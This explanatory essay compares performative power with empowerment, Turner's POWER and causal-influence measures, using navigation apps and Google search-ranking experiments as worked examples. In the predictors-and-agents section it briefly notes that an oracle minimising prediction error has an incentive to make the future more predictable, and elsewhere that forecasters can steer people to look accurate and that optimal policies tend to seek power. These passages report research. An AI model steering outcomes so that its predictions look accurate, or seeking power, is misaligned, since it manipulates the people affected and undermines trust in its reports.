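# Performative power compared with empowerment, option-based power and causal influence

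## What a measure of power has to specify

Performative power measures how much the operator of an algorithm could change the behaviour of the people who use it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed it in *Performative Power* for digital platforms such as video sites, where regulators have trouble even defining the market. Researchers who study artificial agents also use the terms power and influence, but for several different quantities. Some of their measures count the different results an actor can bring about, some estimate how well it could do at many possible goals, and others look at whether it stands to gain by controlling some part of its surroundings.

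If millions of drivers follow a navigation service's traffic forecasts and it forecasts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses this example and adds that a competitor with fewer users would move traffic less. The service's steering capacity is how much its possible actions could change what people do, whether or not it takes those actions. Whether the service is trying to change where people drive is a separate question.

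Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They varied the share of cars following real route suggestions from services such as Google Maps and TomTom, from zero to 100%. The other cars took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors to imitate a driver's imperfect knowledge of the city. At low adoption, the number of road segments in use rose by at most about 1%. With every car on the same service, it fell by 12–14% in Florence, 10–14% in Rome and 4–7% in Milan. Simulated users always follow the suggested route, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in any real city.

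These results are weaker evidence on whether a service is trying to concentrate traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues could not see inside the routing algorithms, and assumed that each one picks a good route for the single driver who asks. On that assumption, the main roads fill because thousands of separate recommendations coincide, without anyone aiming to fill them. TomTom's fuel-saving setting produced emission trends much like those of the other services, so an explicit aim for each trip was a poor guide to the result for the city. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, found a similar unwanted effect in a mathematical model where part of the traffic between two points follows an app and the rest keeps to fixed preferences. The flows settle into a stable equilibrium, but depending on the share of drivers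 using the app, some traffic may pile up at the start and never get through.

### Predictors and agents

A predictor gives an answer because the evidence points to it, while an agent acts because of what it expects the act to cause. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that blocks a pipe only because it happens to be the right size. A thermostat is harder to classify. It holds a room at 20 degrees, but on their account much of the goal belongs to its designers. The same could be true of a navigation service. If a company chose its forecasting model because that model sends drivers past certain shops, the aim would lie in the company's choice of model, even if the software only made forecasts.

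For AI systems, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting the consequences of actions from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. An honest predictor in this sense may well predict that its own forecast will send drivers to the tunnel, but it does not give the forecast for that reason.

A system described as a predictor may still have an incentive to influence what it predicts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, has an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict if its one goal is to minimise its future prediction error. *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out two mathematical pictures of an agent, as a utility maximiser and as an active predictor. An active predictor's beliefs and actions both reduce the same quantity, free energy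 (roughly, how badly its model fits what it senses), so predicting and acting are hardly opposites in that picture.

Having a goal is separate from having the means to steer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses "affordances" for the extent of a system's possible actions, and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A navigation service may have enormous reach without having any goal concerning traffic.

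### The choices behind a measure

"How much could the service change where people drive?" has no answer until someone fills in several blanks.

A measure of power has to specify who acts. A single service that changes its forecasts has little effect on its rival's customers, but all the services together could influence nearly everyone who drives with an app. The actors can also be people. For example, we can measure how much the drivers themselves are able to achieve, and whether that shrinks as the service grows.

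A measure of power also has to specify which actions are available. The service could adjust its forecasts by a minute, redesign its routing from scratch or show each driver a different map. Adding actions to the list can only raise the largest effect or leave it unchanged, so a figure for power means little without the list. The measure also needs a starting point. Hardt and colleagues compare every alternative with the reference action, which is what the platform does now. Finally, the measure needs a time horizon. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a maze in which an actor can move in four directions or stand still. One step allows five actions and three steps allow 125 sequences, though on an open floor those sequences end on only 25 different squares.

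A measure of power also has to specify whose state changes. Hardt and colleagues use the example of a video platform. If the population is the people who make videos, the data might be the length, type and description of what they upload. If it is the viewers, the data might be the minutes each one spends on radical content. The two measurements need not agree, even though the platform and its algorithm are the same. Empowerment, the measure that Salge and colleagues review, includes only effects that the actor itself can later sense.

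The measures differ mostly in how they score the change. Suppose a service can send a commuter over a bridge or through a tunnel.

- Scored by size, the change is the distance between the two trips, say three kilometres.
- Scored by the number of distinguishable results, the answer is two, and it would still be two if the tunnel were thirty kilometres away.
- Scored by usefulness, the answer depends on the goal. The choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to fill the tunnel's toll booths, and possibly not at all to someone who only wants the commuter at work by nine.

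Two measures that both score by size can still give different results if one uses a citywide total and the other uses changes to individuals. Cornacchia and colleagues count the road segments in use across a city, and that count would stay the same if two drivers swapped routes. Performative power would register the swap because it averages over individual participants, and each driver's own record would have changed.

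Scores based on size or on the number of results can be calculated without knowing what the actor wants. Hardt and colleagues present it as an advantage that an investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's objective, or whether the firm achieves it. This is convenient for regulators, but they cannot tell from even a high score whether the service is trying to influence anyone.

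### Potential and exercised influence

Steering capacity is what philosophers call a disposition, a property that something can have without ever displaying it, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "power", "ability" and "capacity" among the words philosophers have used for dispositions. Exercised influence is the change that a system's actual behaviour causes. A service that could send half a city down one street, but never has, possesses a great deal of steering capacity and has exercised no influence on that street.

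Empowerment measures potential power. Salge and colleagues calculate it as if the actor were free to choose any action, regardless of how it usually acts. Performative power also takes the largest effect over a set of possible actions, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe using it both to ask whether a platform could plausibly cause some change and to quantify the effect of something the platform has already done.

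Exercised influence sets a lower bound on capacity but no upper bound. If a change that the service made moved drivers by three kilometres on average, its capacity was at least that large, provided the change was on the list of actions. If the service has moved nobody, its capacity may be anywhere from zero to very large. The simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome by Cornacchia and colleagues estimate the influence that existing services would exercise at various levels of adoption with their current routing. They do not estimate how far a service could concentrate traffic if somebody redesigned it for that purpose.

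### Interventions, rewards, bits and feedback

The measures borrow their mathematics from several fields, and four ideas recur.

**Potential outcomes and interventions.** Given today's traffic forecast, Ana drives to work over the bridge. If the service had forecast a jam there, she would have taken the tunnel. Each of these is a potential outcome, the data a participant would produce if the service took a given action. Nobody can observe both on the same morning, so an estimate has to compare different people or different days. Observation alone can mislead, because rain leads the service to forecast jams and also puts cyclists into cars, so jams would follow such forecasts even if no driver read them. An intervention removes this problem by setting the forecast by hand, whatever the weather. In the causal models that Kenton and colleagues use, an intervention replaces the rule that normally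 produces a variable with a fixed value, written do(*Y* = *y*). Cornacchia and colleagues warn that cars without navigation share roads with cars that have it, so comparing the two groups probably understates the effect.

A **Markov decision process** is the standard model of choice over time in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. It has states, actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for any state and action. A policy picks an action in every state. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. Say a driver at a junction can reach a café worth 5 in one step or a better café worth 6 in two, with no other rewards. At a discount rate of 0.9, the far café is worth 6 × 0.81 = 4.86 and the near one 4.5, so the best policy is to drive on to the far café.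 At 0.5, the far café is worth 1.5 and the near one 2.5, so the best policy is to stop at the near one. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats each reward function as a possible goal and defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

**Entropy and mutual information.** Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. A fair coin has one bit, and four equally likely routes have two. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the service tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to recommend the bridge or the tunnel. If Ana always complies, her road reveals the toss, and the mutual information is one bit. If she ignores the service, it is zero. If she complies with probability three quarters and otherwise takes the other road, it is about 0.19 bits. Mutual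 information is symmetric, so by itself it cannot show whether the recommendation influences Ana or Ana influences the recommendation. Salge and colleagues therefore compute it for actions set by intervention. Mutual information also depends on variation, so it is zero if the service recommends the bridge every day, even if Ana always complies. Empowerment avoids this by considering how the service could vary its recommendations.

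A **performative prediction** changes the thing it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any authoritative forecast would alter the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast will come true even after it is published. Suppose the share of drivers who take the bridge equals 0.8 minus 0.6 times the share that the service forecasts. A forecast of 20% produces 68%, a forecast of 80% produces 32%, and a forecast of 50% produces 50%. A service that publishes 50% every morning has a perfect record, but the record doesn't show that the service could have put the share anywhere between 20% and 80%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a forecaster can predict well either by learning existing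 patterns or by steering people towards patterns that are easier to predict.

The table lists each measure with the question it is used to answer. Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, always in capitals. Individual power is a related measure of what people, rather than machines, can achieve.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Performative power | How far could any available action move participants' data, on average, from where the reference action leaves them? |
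| Empowerment | How many bits could an actor send from its actions to what it later senses? |
| POWER | How well could an actor do from a given state, on average over many reward functions? |
| Individual power | How well could a person attain each of a set of candidate goals? |
| Average causal effect | How much does one particular action change an outcome? |
| Information flow | How many bits pass from one variable to another when someone sets the first according to a given distribution? |
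| Control incentive | Does an optimal decision-maker's utility depend on its decision by way of this variable? |

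## Performative power: how far a population's data would move

Hardt and colleagues define performative power, written P, as

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

In the formula, z(u) is the data for a participant *u* under the reference action, z_f(u) is the potential outcome under action *f*, and "dist" is the distance between the two. E is the expected value of that distance, used because people do not respond the same way every time. The sum and the division by |U| average the result over all participants in the population U. The supremum, written "sup", is the largest average that any action in the set F achieves, or the value the averages approach if no single action reaches it.

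The table shows which road four commuters would take under three forecasts. The service currently forecasts no jams, and for now each driver responds only to the forecast, whatever the others do.

| Driver | No jams (reference action) | Jam on the bridge | Jam in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bridge | tunnel | bridge |
| Ben | bridge | bridge | bridge |
| Chloe | tunnel | tunnel | bridge |
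| Dev | tunnel | tunnel | bridge |
| Average change | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The distance here is 1 if a driver changes road and 0 otherwise. Forecasting a jam on the bridge makes one driver in four change road, and forecasting a jam in the tunnel makes two in four change, so P is 0.5.

P depends on the population. For Chloe and Dev alone, P is 1. If the population also includes four people who commute by train and never look at the forecast, P falls to 0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general rule that if a group makes up a share α of a larger population, P for the larger population is at least α times P for the group, because the people outside the group cannot contribute less than zero.

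P depends just as much on which data the investigator records and how the distance between outcomes is measured. Suppose the investigator records kilometres driven, and the change of road adds three kilometres to Ana's trip but only one each to Chloe's and Dev's. The bridge warning now has an average effect of 0.75 km and the tunnel warning 0.5 km, so P is 0.75 km and comes from a different action than before. If the investigator records arrival times instead and the two roads are equally fast, P is zero. Hardt and colleagues measure distance for recommended content by adding up the changes in every item's share of a person's consumption. A driver who leaves the bridge for the tunnel would count twice under that rule, once for each road, and P in the original example would double to 1.

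If the service can only issue warnings about the bridge, P is 0.25. If it can show each driver a different forecast, it can warn Ana about the bridge, and Chloe and Dev about the tunnel. This raises P to 0.75 but no higher, because nothing on the list moves Ben.

P also depends on the reference action. If the service were already forecasting a jam in the tunnel, all four drivers would be on the bridge, and changing to a bridge warning would move three of them. P would then be 0.75, with the same drivers and the same three forecasts. As long as the list of forecasts stays the same, choosing a different reference action from it can at most double or halve P, because the distance between two actions is at most the sum of their distances from a third.

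The expected value is hard to measure because nobody can observe both of the outcomes that the formula pairs. Suppose Ben ignores forecasts and tosses a coin each morning. He contributes nothing to P if we assume the same toss under both forecasts, but a half if we assume a separate toss under each, even though the forecast has no effect on him. Investigators can avoid this problem by comparing the averages of two groups, because the difference between the averages is never larger than the average difference between the pairs.

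### No objective, and one action is enough

The formula has no term for the firm's objective, so a service run for profit and one run to cut pollution have the same P if their users would respond identically to the same list of actions. However, Hardt and colleagues prove that P limits how much accuracy a firm could gain by steering people.

Economists' usual measures of market power require more knowledge of the market than performative power does. The Lerner index measures how far a firm can raise its price above its costs, but Hardt and colleagues object that nobody knows the competitive benchmark on digital platforms. Measures based on market share require defining the market's boundary, and they count a dormant account the same as a busy one. If a regulator overlooks a rival navigation app, the market shares it calculates will be wrong. A measurement of how drivers respond to the forecasts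 includes the rival's effect, because drivers who can easily consult another app will respond less.

An investigator who tested only the bridge warning would find 0.25, which is a lower bound on P. To get an upper bound, the investigator would have to test every action or assume something about how people behave.

### What people will pay to comply

Hardt and colleagues derive an upper bound from strategic classification, a model in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. For example, a video creator might lengthen her videos so that a platform recommends them. If the recommendation is worth γ to her and her best alternative, perhaps another platform, is worth β, she will put in effort worth at most the surplus Δγ = γ − β to meet the platform's rule, or none if the alternative is better. If meeting the rule would take more effort than that, she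 leaves her videos unchanged.

For a monopoly, this gives

P ≤ 2LΔγ

where L is the largest distance that one unit of cost can buy. Suppose a recommendation is worth ten hours of work and the alternative is worth four, so the surplus is six hours. If an hour of work changes the length of a video by at most two minutes, then P is at most 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 minutes. The factor of two is there because creators may already have adapted to the current rule. A creator who has stretched her videos by twelve minutes might respond to the opposite rule by cutting them to twelve minutes below their original length.

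A better outside option shrinks the surplus and lowers the bound. When the alternative is as good as the platform, P is zero even for a monopoly.

Personalization increases performative power. Under a common rule, such as a minimum length for every video, creators already above the minimum have no reason to change and those far below it don't try to reach it, so the firm cannot move everyone as far as they would be willing to go. Hardt and colleagues prove that it can if it is free to set a separate rule for each person. P then equals the furthest distance each participant would be willing to move, averaged over all participants.

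The gap between the two cases can be wide. Suppose there is a single feature with a cutoff, cost equals distance, and the starting cutoff is one where a participant is as likely to qualify as not. Hardt and colleagues then guarantee only that P is at least half the surplus multiplied by the share of people within half a surplus above the cutoff. With a surplus of six and 10% of people in that band, the guaranteed minimum is 0.3, while the upper bound is 12.

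The model assumes that people know the rule and weigh pros and cons perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that economists and sociologists have long criticised these assumptions, and that the model predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not match what people do. Also, if people can change their behaviour without effort or expense, L is infinite and the bound is uninformative. The bound is therefore more useful for creators, who have to remake their videos, than for viewers, who only have to click on something else.

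### When two firms are enough to bring P to zero

In a model by Hardt and colleagues, competition can eliminate a firm's performative power, though the result depends on several assumptions. Two lenders offer identical loans, and each approves everyone who scores above its cutoff. A lender earns a fixed amount on a borrower who repays and loses the same amount on one who defaults. Borrowers go to the lender with the lower cutoff, and choose at random if the cutoffs are equal.

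At the symmetric equilibrium, half of the approved borrowers repay and neither lender makes a profit. If one lender raises its cutoff, all its borrowers move to the other lender, where the cutoff is the same as before, so they have no reason to change their scores. If it lowers its cutoff, it gains every borrower but loses money. Hardt and colleagues exclude loss-making rules from the action set, so no remaining action changes anybody's score, and P = 0.

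The result depends heavily on excluding loss-making rules. A lender able to absorb losses could lower its cutoff for a year, and borrowers would adjust their scores to the new rule. Including that move in the action set would make P positive. The proof also requires the services to be perfect substitutes, a single feature with a cutoff, a finite L, and a probability of repayment that rises steadily with the score.

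Competition reduces performative power less when people do not shop around. Hardt and colleagues also consider an economy in which each participant picks one of *C* firms at random, and there each firm has at most 1/*C* of a monopolist's performative power. With two firms, each could have half a monopolist's power or none, depending on how readily people switch. Even when each firm has no power separately, the firms regain a monopolist's power if they collude.

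### Measurements on search pages

Researchers have measured P mostly through the position of links and advertisements. Hardt and colleagues turn existing studies of position into lower bounds on P with a method they call discrete display design. A platform scores each item for each user and shows the highest scorers in order. If the action set contains every adjustment to the scores no larger than the widest gap between first and second place, one of those adjustments swaps the top two items for every user at once. If the demoted item loses a certain number of clicks on average, P is at least that number.

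The method must assume no interference, meaning that what a person consumes depends only on the arrangement they see, not on what the platform shows anyone else. Without this assumption, an investigator could not use the effect of a swap on one viewer to infer what happens when the platform makes the swap for everybody.

Hardt and colleagues apply the method to a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, treating each search as a separate participant. Narayanan and Kalyanam compared advertisements whose ranking scores fell just on either side of the line between first and second place, so position was the main difference between them. The first slot added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about one click for every 208 times the advertisement appeared. Advertisements in the second slot received 0.02326 clicks per impression, so the gain is about 21%. Hardt and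 colleagues report the estimate without a margin of error. It applies most directly to advertisements with nearly equal scores, and swapping a strong advertisement with a weak one could have a different effect.

Two years after the definition, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) reported a direct experiment in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them, which let them imitate a change to the ranking without access to Google's or Bing's algorithm. For each search, the extension hid the page, picked one of several arrangements at random, moved or hid the relevant items and then revealed the result. This usually took about 40 milliseconds. A person who reloaded the page or repeated the search got the same arrangement again.

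The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants and recorded about 57,000 searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues dropped each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently just after joining, and kept 45,625 clicks after cleaning. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the share of clicks going to the original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put this relative loss at 42% in their introduction and at 44% in their detailed results. The table gives the losses for the other arrangements they tested on the first result.

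| Change | Compared with | Clicks the first result lost |
|---|---|---|
| Down one place | Google's normal page | 42–44% |
| Down two places | Google's normal page | over 50% |
| Shopping box added | page without the box | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | page without either | 44% |
| Down one place, box added | page without the box | 53% |
| Down one place, ads and box added | page without either | 66% |

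The percentages are relative to the clicks the result would otherwise have received. P is an absolute difference, so the first two rows give lower bounds on P of 0.19 and 0.27 clicks per search.

The 66% figure uses a baseline page that Google was not showing. The extension could hide things but not add them, so the researchers took searches where Google had shown a shopping box and removed the box and the ads for some users. This baseline suits the purpose of the comparison, which was to judge something Google had already done. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, after Google had demoted rival services and put its own products in prominent boxes. However, the 66% figure has the wrong reference action for measuring how far Google could move clicks from its current page.

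The 66% figure also comes from a small part of the data. Searches with a shopping box made up 3.2% of the total, which is fewer than 2,000 clicks shared among seven arrangements. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show confidence intervals on their charts, calculated by resampling the data 200 times, but do not state them as numbers in the text. A rough calculation, assuming the seven arrangements had equal shares of the clicks, gives a 95% interval of about two points either way around the 19-point drop and about eight points either way around the 25-point drop behind the 66% figure. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats every click as independent, although the same 85 people made all of them.

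On Bing, swapping the first two results seemed to have an even larger effect, but the estimate comes from only about 600 searches, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution.

The participants were recruited personally or by e-mail, so the sample does not represent search users in general. In its decision, the Commission reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places, which offers some reassurance. The data are now more than two and a half years old and describe the results page as it looked then.

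The changes were also deliberately mild. The Commission's case included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore made only small rearrangements, and found no sign in early feedback that users had noticed them. So the results are lower bounds in a practical sense too. Google could do far more to its results page than swap two links, but an experiment with drastic changes would soon be measuring users' annoyance at the changes.

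An effect on clicks does not by itself establish power over a market, because the action and the outcome can belong to different markets, as when a change to a search engine affects the visitors of a shopping site. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect the two with a hypothetical case in which 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They take 66% as the possible loss of clicks in first place and reduce it by a fifth to be cautious about second place. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The shares are assumptions, although the Commission's decision reports that up to 82% of traffic to comparison shopping services came through Google. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sensibly conclude that neither a strong effect on the page nor a large market share is enough by itself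 to show power over a market.

### Where the measure breaks down

**Interference.** Experiments on individuals require people to be independent of one another, but the definition of P does not, since z_f(u) is what *u* would do if the firm took the action for everyone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think the independence assumption is reasonable for clicks on search advertisements over a short period, because users generally do not see each other's clicks.

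This assumption is plainly false on roads. Suppose 1,000 drivers use the bridge, and the tunnel has room for 200 more cars before it becomes the slower road. A researcher shows a bridge warning to ten drivers, all ten take the tunnel, and the estimated effect is 1. If the service showed the warning to everyone, 200 drivers would switch before the tunnel filled, and the rest would stay on the bridge. The true effect is 0.2, so the researcher's "lower bound" is five times too high. The estimate can also be too low. If people watch what their friends watch, promoting a film to a few isolated viewers will understate the effect of promoting it to everybody.

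Hardt and colleagues treat an action as a predictor that the firm deploys at one moment, but many worries about platforms concern slow change. Suppose a video service can shift the average viewer's consumption of some genre by two minutes a month, and each month's change builds on the last. A regulator who measures P every month, using the current algorithm as the reference action, will find two minutes each time and miss the 24 minutes that accumulate over a year. The regulator could instead keep the original reference and include whole sequences of changes in the list of actions. This fits the formula but requires estimating what viewers would have watched after a year if the service had changed nothing.

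**Individuals and totals.** Suppose half of a city's drivers take the bridge and half take the tunnel, and the service can make every driver switch. Each person's record would change completely, so P = 1, even though the distribution of traffic would stay the same, with half on each road.

If P is small, no available action can shift the distribution far from where it is now, but a large P doesn't show that any action can. In one of their proofs, Hardt and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that would turn one distribution into another. One way to turn the old distribution into the new one is for each person to change as they actually did. The Wasserstein distance can therefore be no larger than the average individual change, which is no larger than P.

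The swap is also hard to measure. A researcher who compared the totals for two randomly chosen groups would find half of each group on the bridge and conclude that there was no effect, although P is 1. To detect the change, the researcher would have to sort drivers by their usual road beforehand. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare average click rates, which would also understate P if a new arrangement drew some people towards a link and drove others away from it, because these changes would cancel out.

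Averaging over people also hides how unevenly an effect is spread. A service that can add one minute of radical videos to everyone's day has the same P as one that can add 100 minutes for one viewer in a hundred and nothing for the rest, though most people would be more alarmed by the second.

**Harm.** Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate concepts, and suggest using P to flag situations that deserve a closer look. A flood warning service that can empty a valley in an hour has very high performative power, which presumably benefits the people who live there. To make P track harm more closely, they recommend recording the features that matter to people's welfare, choosing a distance that reflects their utility, and listing only actions the firm might really take. In the creator example, using the cost of remaking a video as the distance would measure the burden on creators,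 but measuring the effect on viewers would require a different distance.

Even a well-chosen distance doesn't measure the direction of a change. If the data are the minutes each person spends commuting, an action that shortens everyone's commute by ten minutes gives the same P as one that lengthens it by ten minutes.

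## Empowerment: how many different results an actor can bring about

Performative power measures how far an actor could move people's data. Empowerment measures how many different results the actor could choose between, and how reliably it could produce each one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 with animals and robots in mind. As Salge and colleagues recount, they wanted one formula that would treat money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium in the same way. The formula is

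Empowerment = max_{p(a)} I(A; S)

Here A is the actor's action or sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two when someone sets the actions by intervention. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) over all choices of p(a), the probability of each action.

Engineers use the same formula to calculate the capacity of a communication channel, such as a telephone line. Capacity is the largest number of bits per use that a sender can transmit reliably. In empowerment, the actor is both sender and receiver. Its actions are the input, the world is the channel, and what its sensors then receive is the output. The formula takes a maximum because capacity is a property of the channel and doesn't depend on which messages people actually send.

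If an actor can produce any of N results at will and can tell them apart, it can use each result as a different signal. It conveys the most information, log₂ N bits, by using all N results equally often. A choice between two roads gives one bit, and a choice among four gives two bits. In the maze described earlier, the actor can reach 25 different squares in three steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, regardless of how many sequences lead to each square.

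Noise lowers empowerment. When Ana complies only three times in four, the capacity is the 0.19 bits calculated earlier. Someone using her choice of road to send coded messages could send about 19 bits in a hundred mornings. Since 2 to the power of 0.19 is 1.14, the service effectively chooses between 1.14 results, where 1 would mean it had no choice.

The probabilities that give the maximum are used only in the calculation and aren't a prediction of what the actor will do. Salge and colleagues note that this is true even of a robot built to seek empowerment. The robot heads for states where the score is high, but has no reason to choose its actions there in the proportions the formula used. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, accordingly treat empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its surroundings, and a particular control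 program may achieve less than that maximum.

### Finding the best mix of actions

When every action has a single certain result, finding the capacity only requires counting. With noise, researchers usually use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how often each result would occur under that mix.
3. Score each action by how far its results differ from the mix: d(a) = Σ_s p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)].
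4. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, which is the mutual information, almost stops rising.

Suppose Ana takes the tunnel when the service forecasts a jam on the bridge, takes the bridge when it forecasts a jam in the tunnel, and tosses a coin when it publishes nothing. If the service chooses these three options with equal probability, she takes each road half the time. Each warning makes her choice of road certain, so its score is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1. Publishing nothing leaves each road's probability at one half, so its score is 0. Step 4 therefore doubles the weight of both warnings and leaves the weight of publishing nothing unchanged.

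| Round | Bridge warning | Tunnel warning | No forecast | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The highest score in any round is at least as large as the capacity. Here it is 1 from the first round, so after one round we know that the capacity is between 0.667 and 1.

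The choice of probabilities matters most when many actions do the same thing. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an actor with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If all 100 are equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (units based on natural logarithms, each about 1.44 bits). The capacity is about 0.69 nats, or one bit. The best mix gives half the probability to the odd action and spreads the rest over the other 99. Blahut–Arimoto finds this mix in one round because the odd action's score multiplies its weight by 100, from 0.01 to 1, while the combined weight of the others rises from 0.99 to 1, making the two equal.

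Jung and colleagues give a second example with two actions and three states, one of which is a trap that the actor cannot leave. From one of the other states, the two actions lead to different states, but many longer action sequences end in the trap. The table shows the effective number of results from that starting state.

| Steps | Possible sequences | Equal probabilities | Best probabilities |
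|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.14 | 2 |

With equal probabilities, the actor seems to lose nearly all its influence as it looks further ahead, although it can still choose between two outcomes. The capacity stays at 2 because the best mix of probabilities is not affected by the duplicates.

### What the number depends on

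**Horizon.** Looking more steps ahead raises empowerment in an open maze, but it can lower it elsewhere. From the remaining state in Jung and colleagues' example, the effective number of results rises from 1.71 at one step to 2.17 at two, then falls to 2.02 at five, presumably because more of the sequences end in the trap. A longer horizon also takes much more computation, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

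**Feedback.** Most empowerment calculations are open-loop, meaning the actor fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose Ana picks one of two roads at random, and halfway to work the service can tell her to carry on or switch. If the service must choose its message before she leaves home, either message leaves her equally likely to finish on either road, so its empowerment over her final road is zero. If it can first see which road she is on, it can put her on either one, so its empowerment is one bit. Closed-loop versions of the measure use directed information, which counts how much the actions so far help predict each new observation, given the earlier observations. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases, but an online service that watches how its users respond seems to be an exception.

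**Knowledge of the situation.** Suppose half of all drivers do what the service recommends and the other half do the opposite. If the service cannot tell the two groups apart, its recommendation gives no information about what a randomly chosen driver will do, and its empowerment is zero. If it can tell them apart, its empowerment over each driver is one bit. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing more about the current state can raise average empowerment but never lower it. This is a different argument for the conclusion that personalization increases power.

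The sensor probably matters most for a platform, because influence that the actor cannot perceive does not count. If a navigation company keeps no record of the roads its users take, it has no empowerment over their choice of road, even though its forecasts still influence that choice. A privacy law that made the company delete location data would lower its empowerment, perhaps without changing the traffic. Takahashi and Hayashi separate "observation empowerment", measured at the actor's sensors, from "state empowerment", measured on the full state of the world. A regulator would presumably want to measure state empowerment, with S defined as the roads that people actually take.

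Empowerment also depends on the sensor's resolution. Say a service can make Ana arrive at any time in a 32-minute window. If it records arrivals to the minute, it can tell 32 results apart and has five bits of empowerment. If it records them to the nearest quarter of a minute, it has seven bits, though its effect on Ana is the same. Performative power, measured using her arrival time in minutes, would be almost the same in both cases. With unlimited precision and no noise, every action would have a distinct result, and Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment would then always be at its maximum. They add a little random noise to their simulations to avoid this.

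### Empowerment seen from the drivers' side

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. They prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that its plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Given the history so far, an agent produces an action and an environment produces an observation, so swapping the names "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. As her pile of chips grows, she has more bets to choose from and Bob has more to respond to.

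A navigation service's environment is its drivers, so the service's empowerment is the drivers' plasticity. If drivers ignore the forecasts, improving the service's software cannot give it any empowerment. Its empowerment can also rise or fall while the service stays the same, for example when drivers start listening to traffic news on the radio.

A driver who avoids a real jam because of an accurate forecast is as plastic as one who is fooled by a false forecast, so high plasticity does not mean that drivers are gullible. Abel and colleagues apply the measure only to outward behaviour, so it would miss a forecast that worried drivers without changing their route, although they say that the same mathematics could apply to an agent's internal state.

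Applying the result requires distinguishing potential from actual influence. Abel and colleagues state it for one agent paired with one environment. If the agent is a service that follows a fixed, deterministic rule, anyone who knows the rule and the earlier observations also knows its next forecast. The directed information from forecasts to drivers is then zero, even if every driver obeys. Measuring the service's capacity to steer drivers therefore requires taking the maximum over the ways it could behave. The equality still holds for this maximum, since exchanging the roles in the definition of plasticity gives the same maximum.

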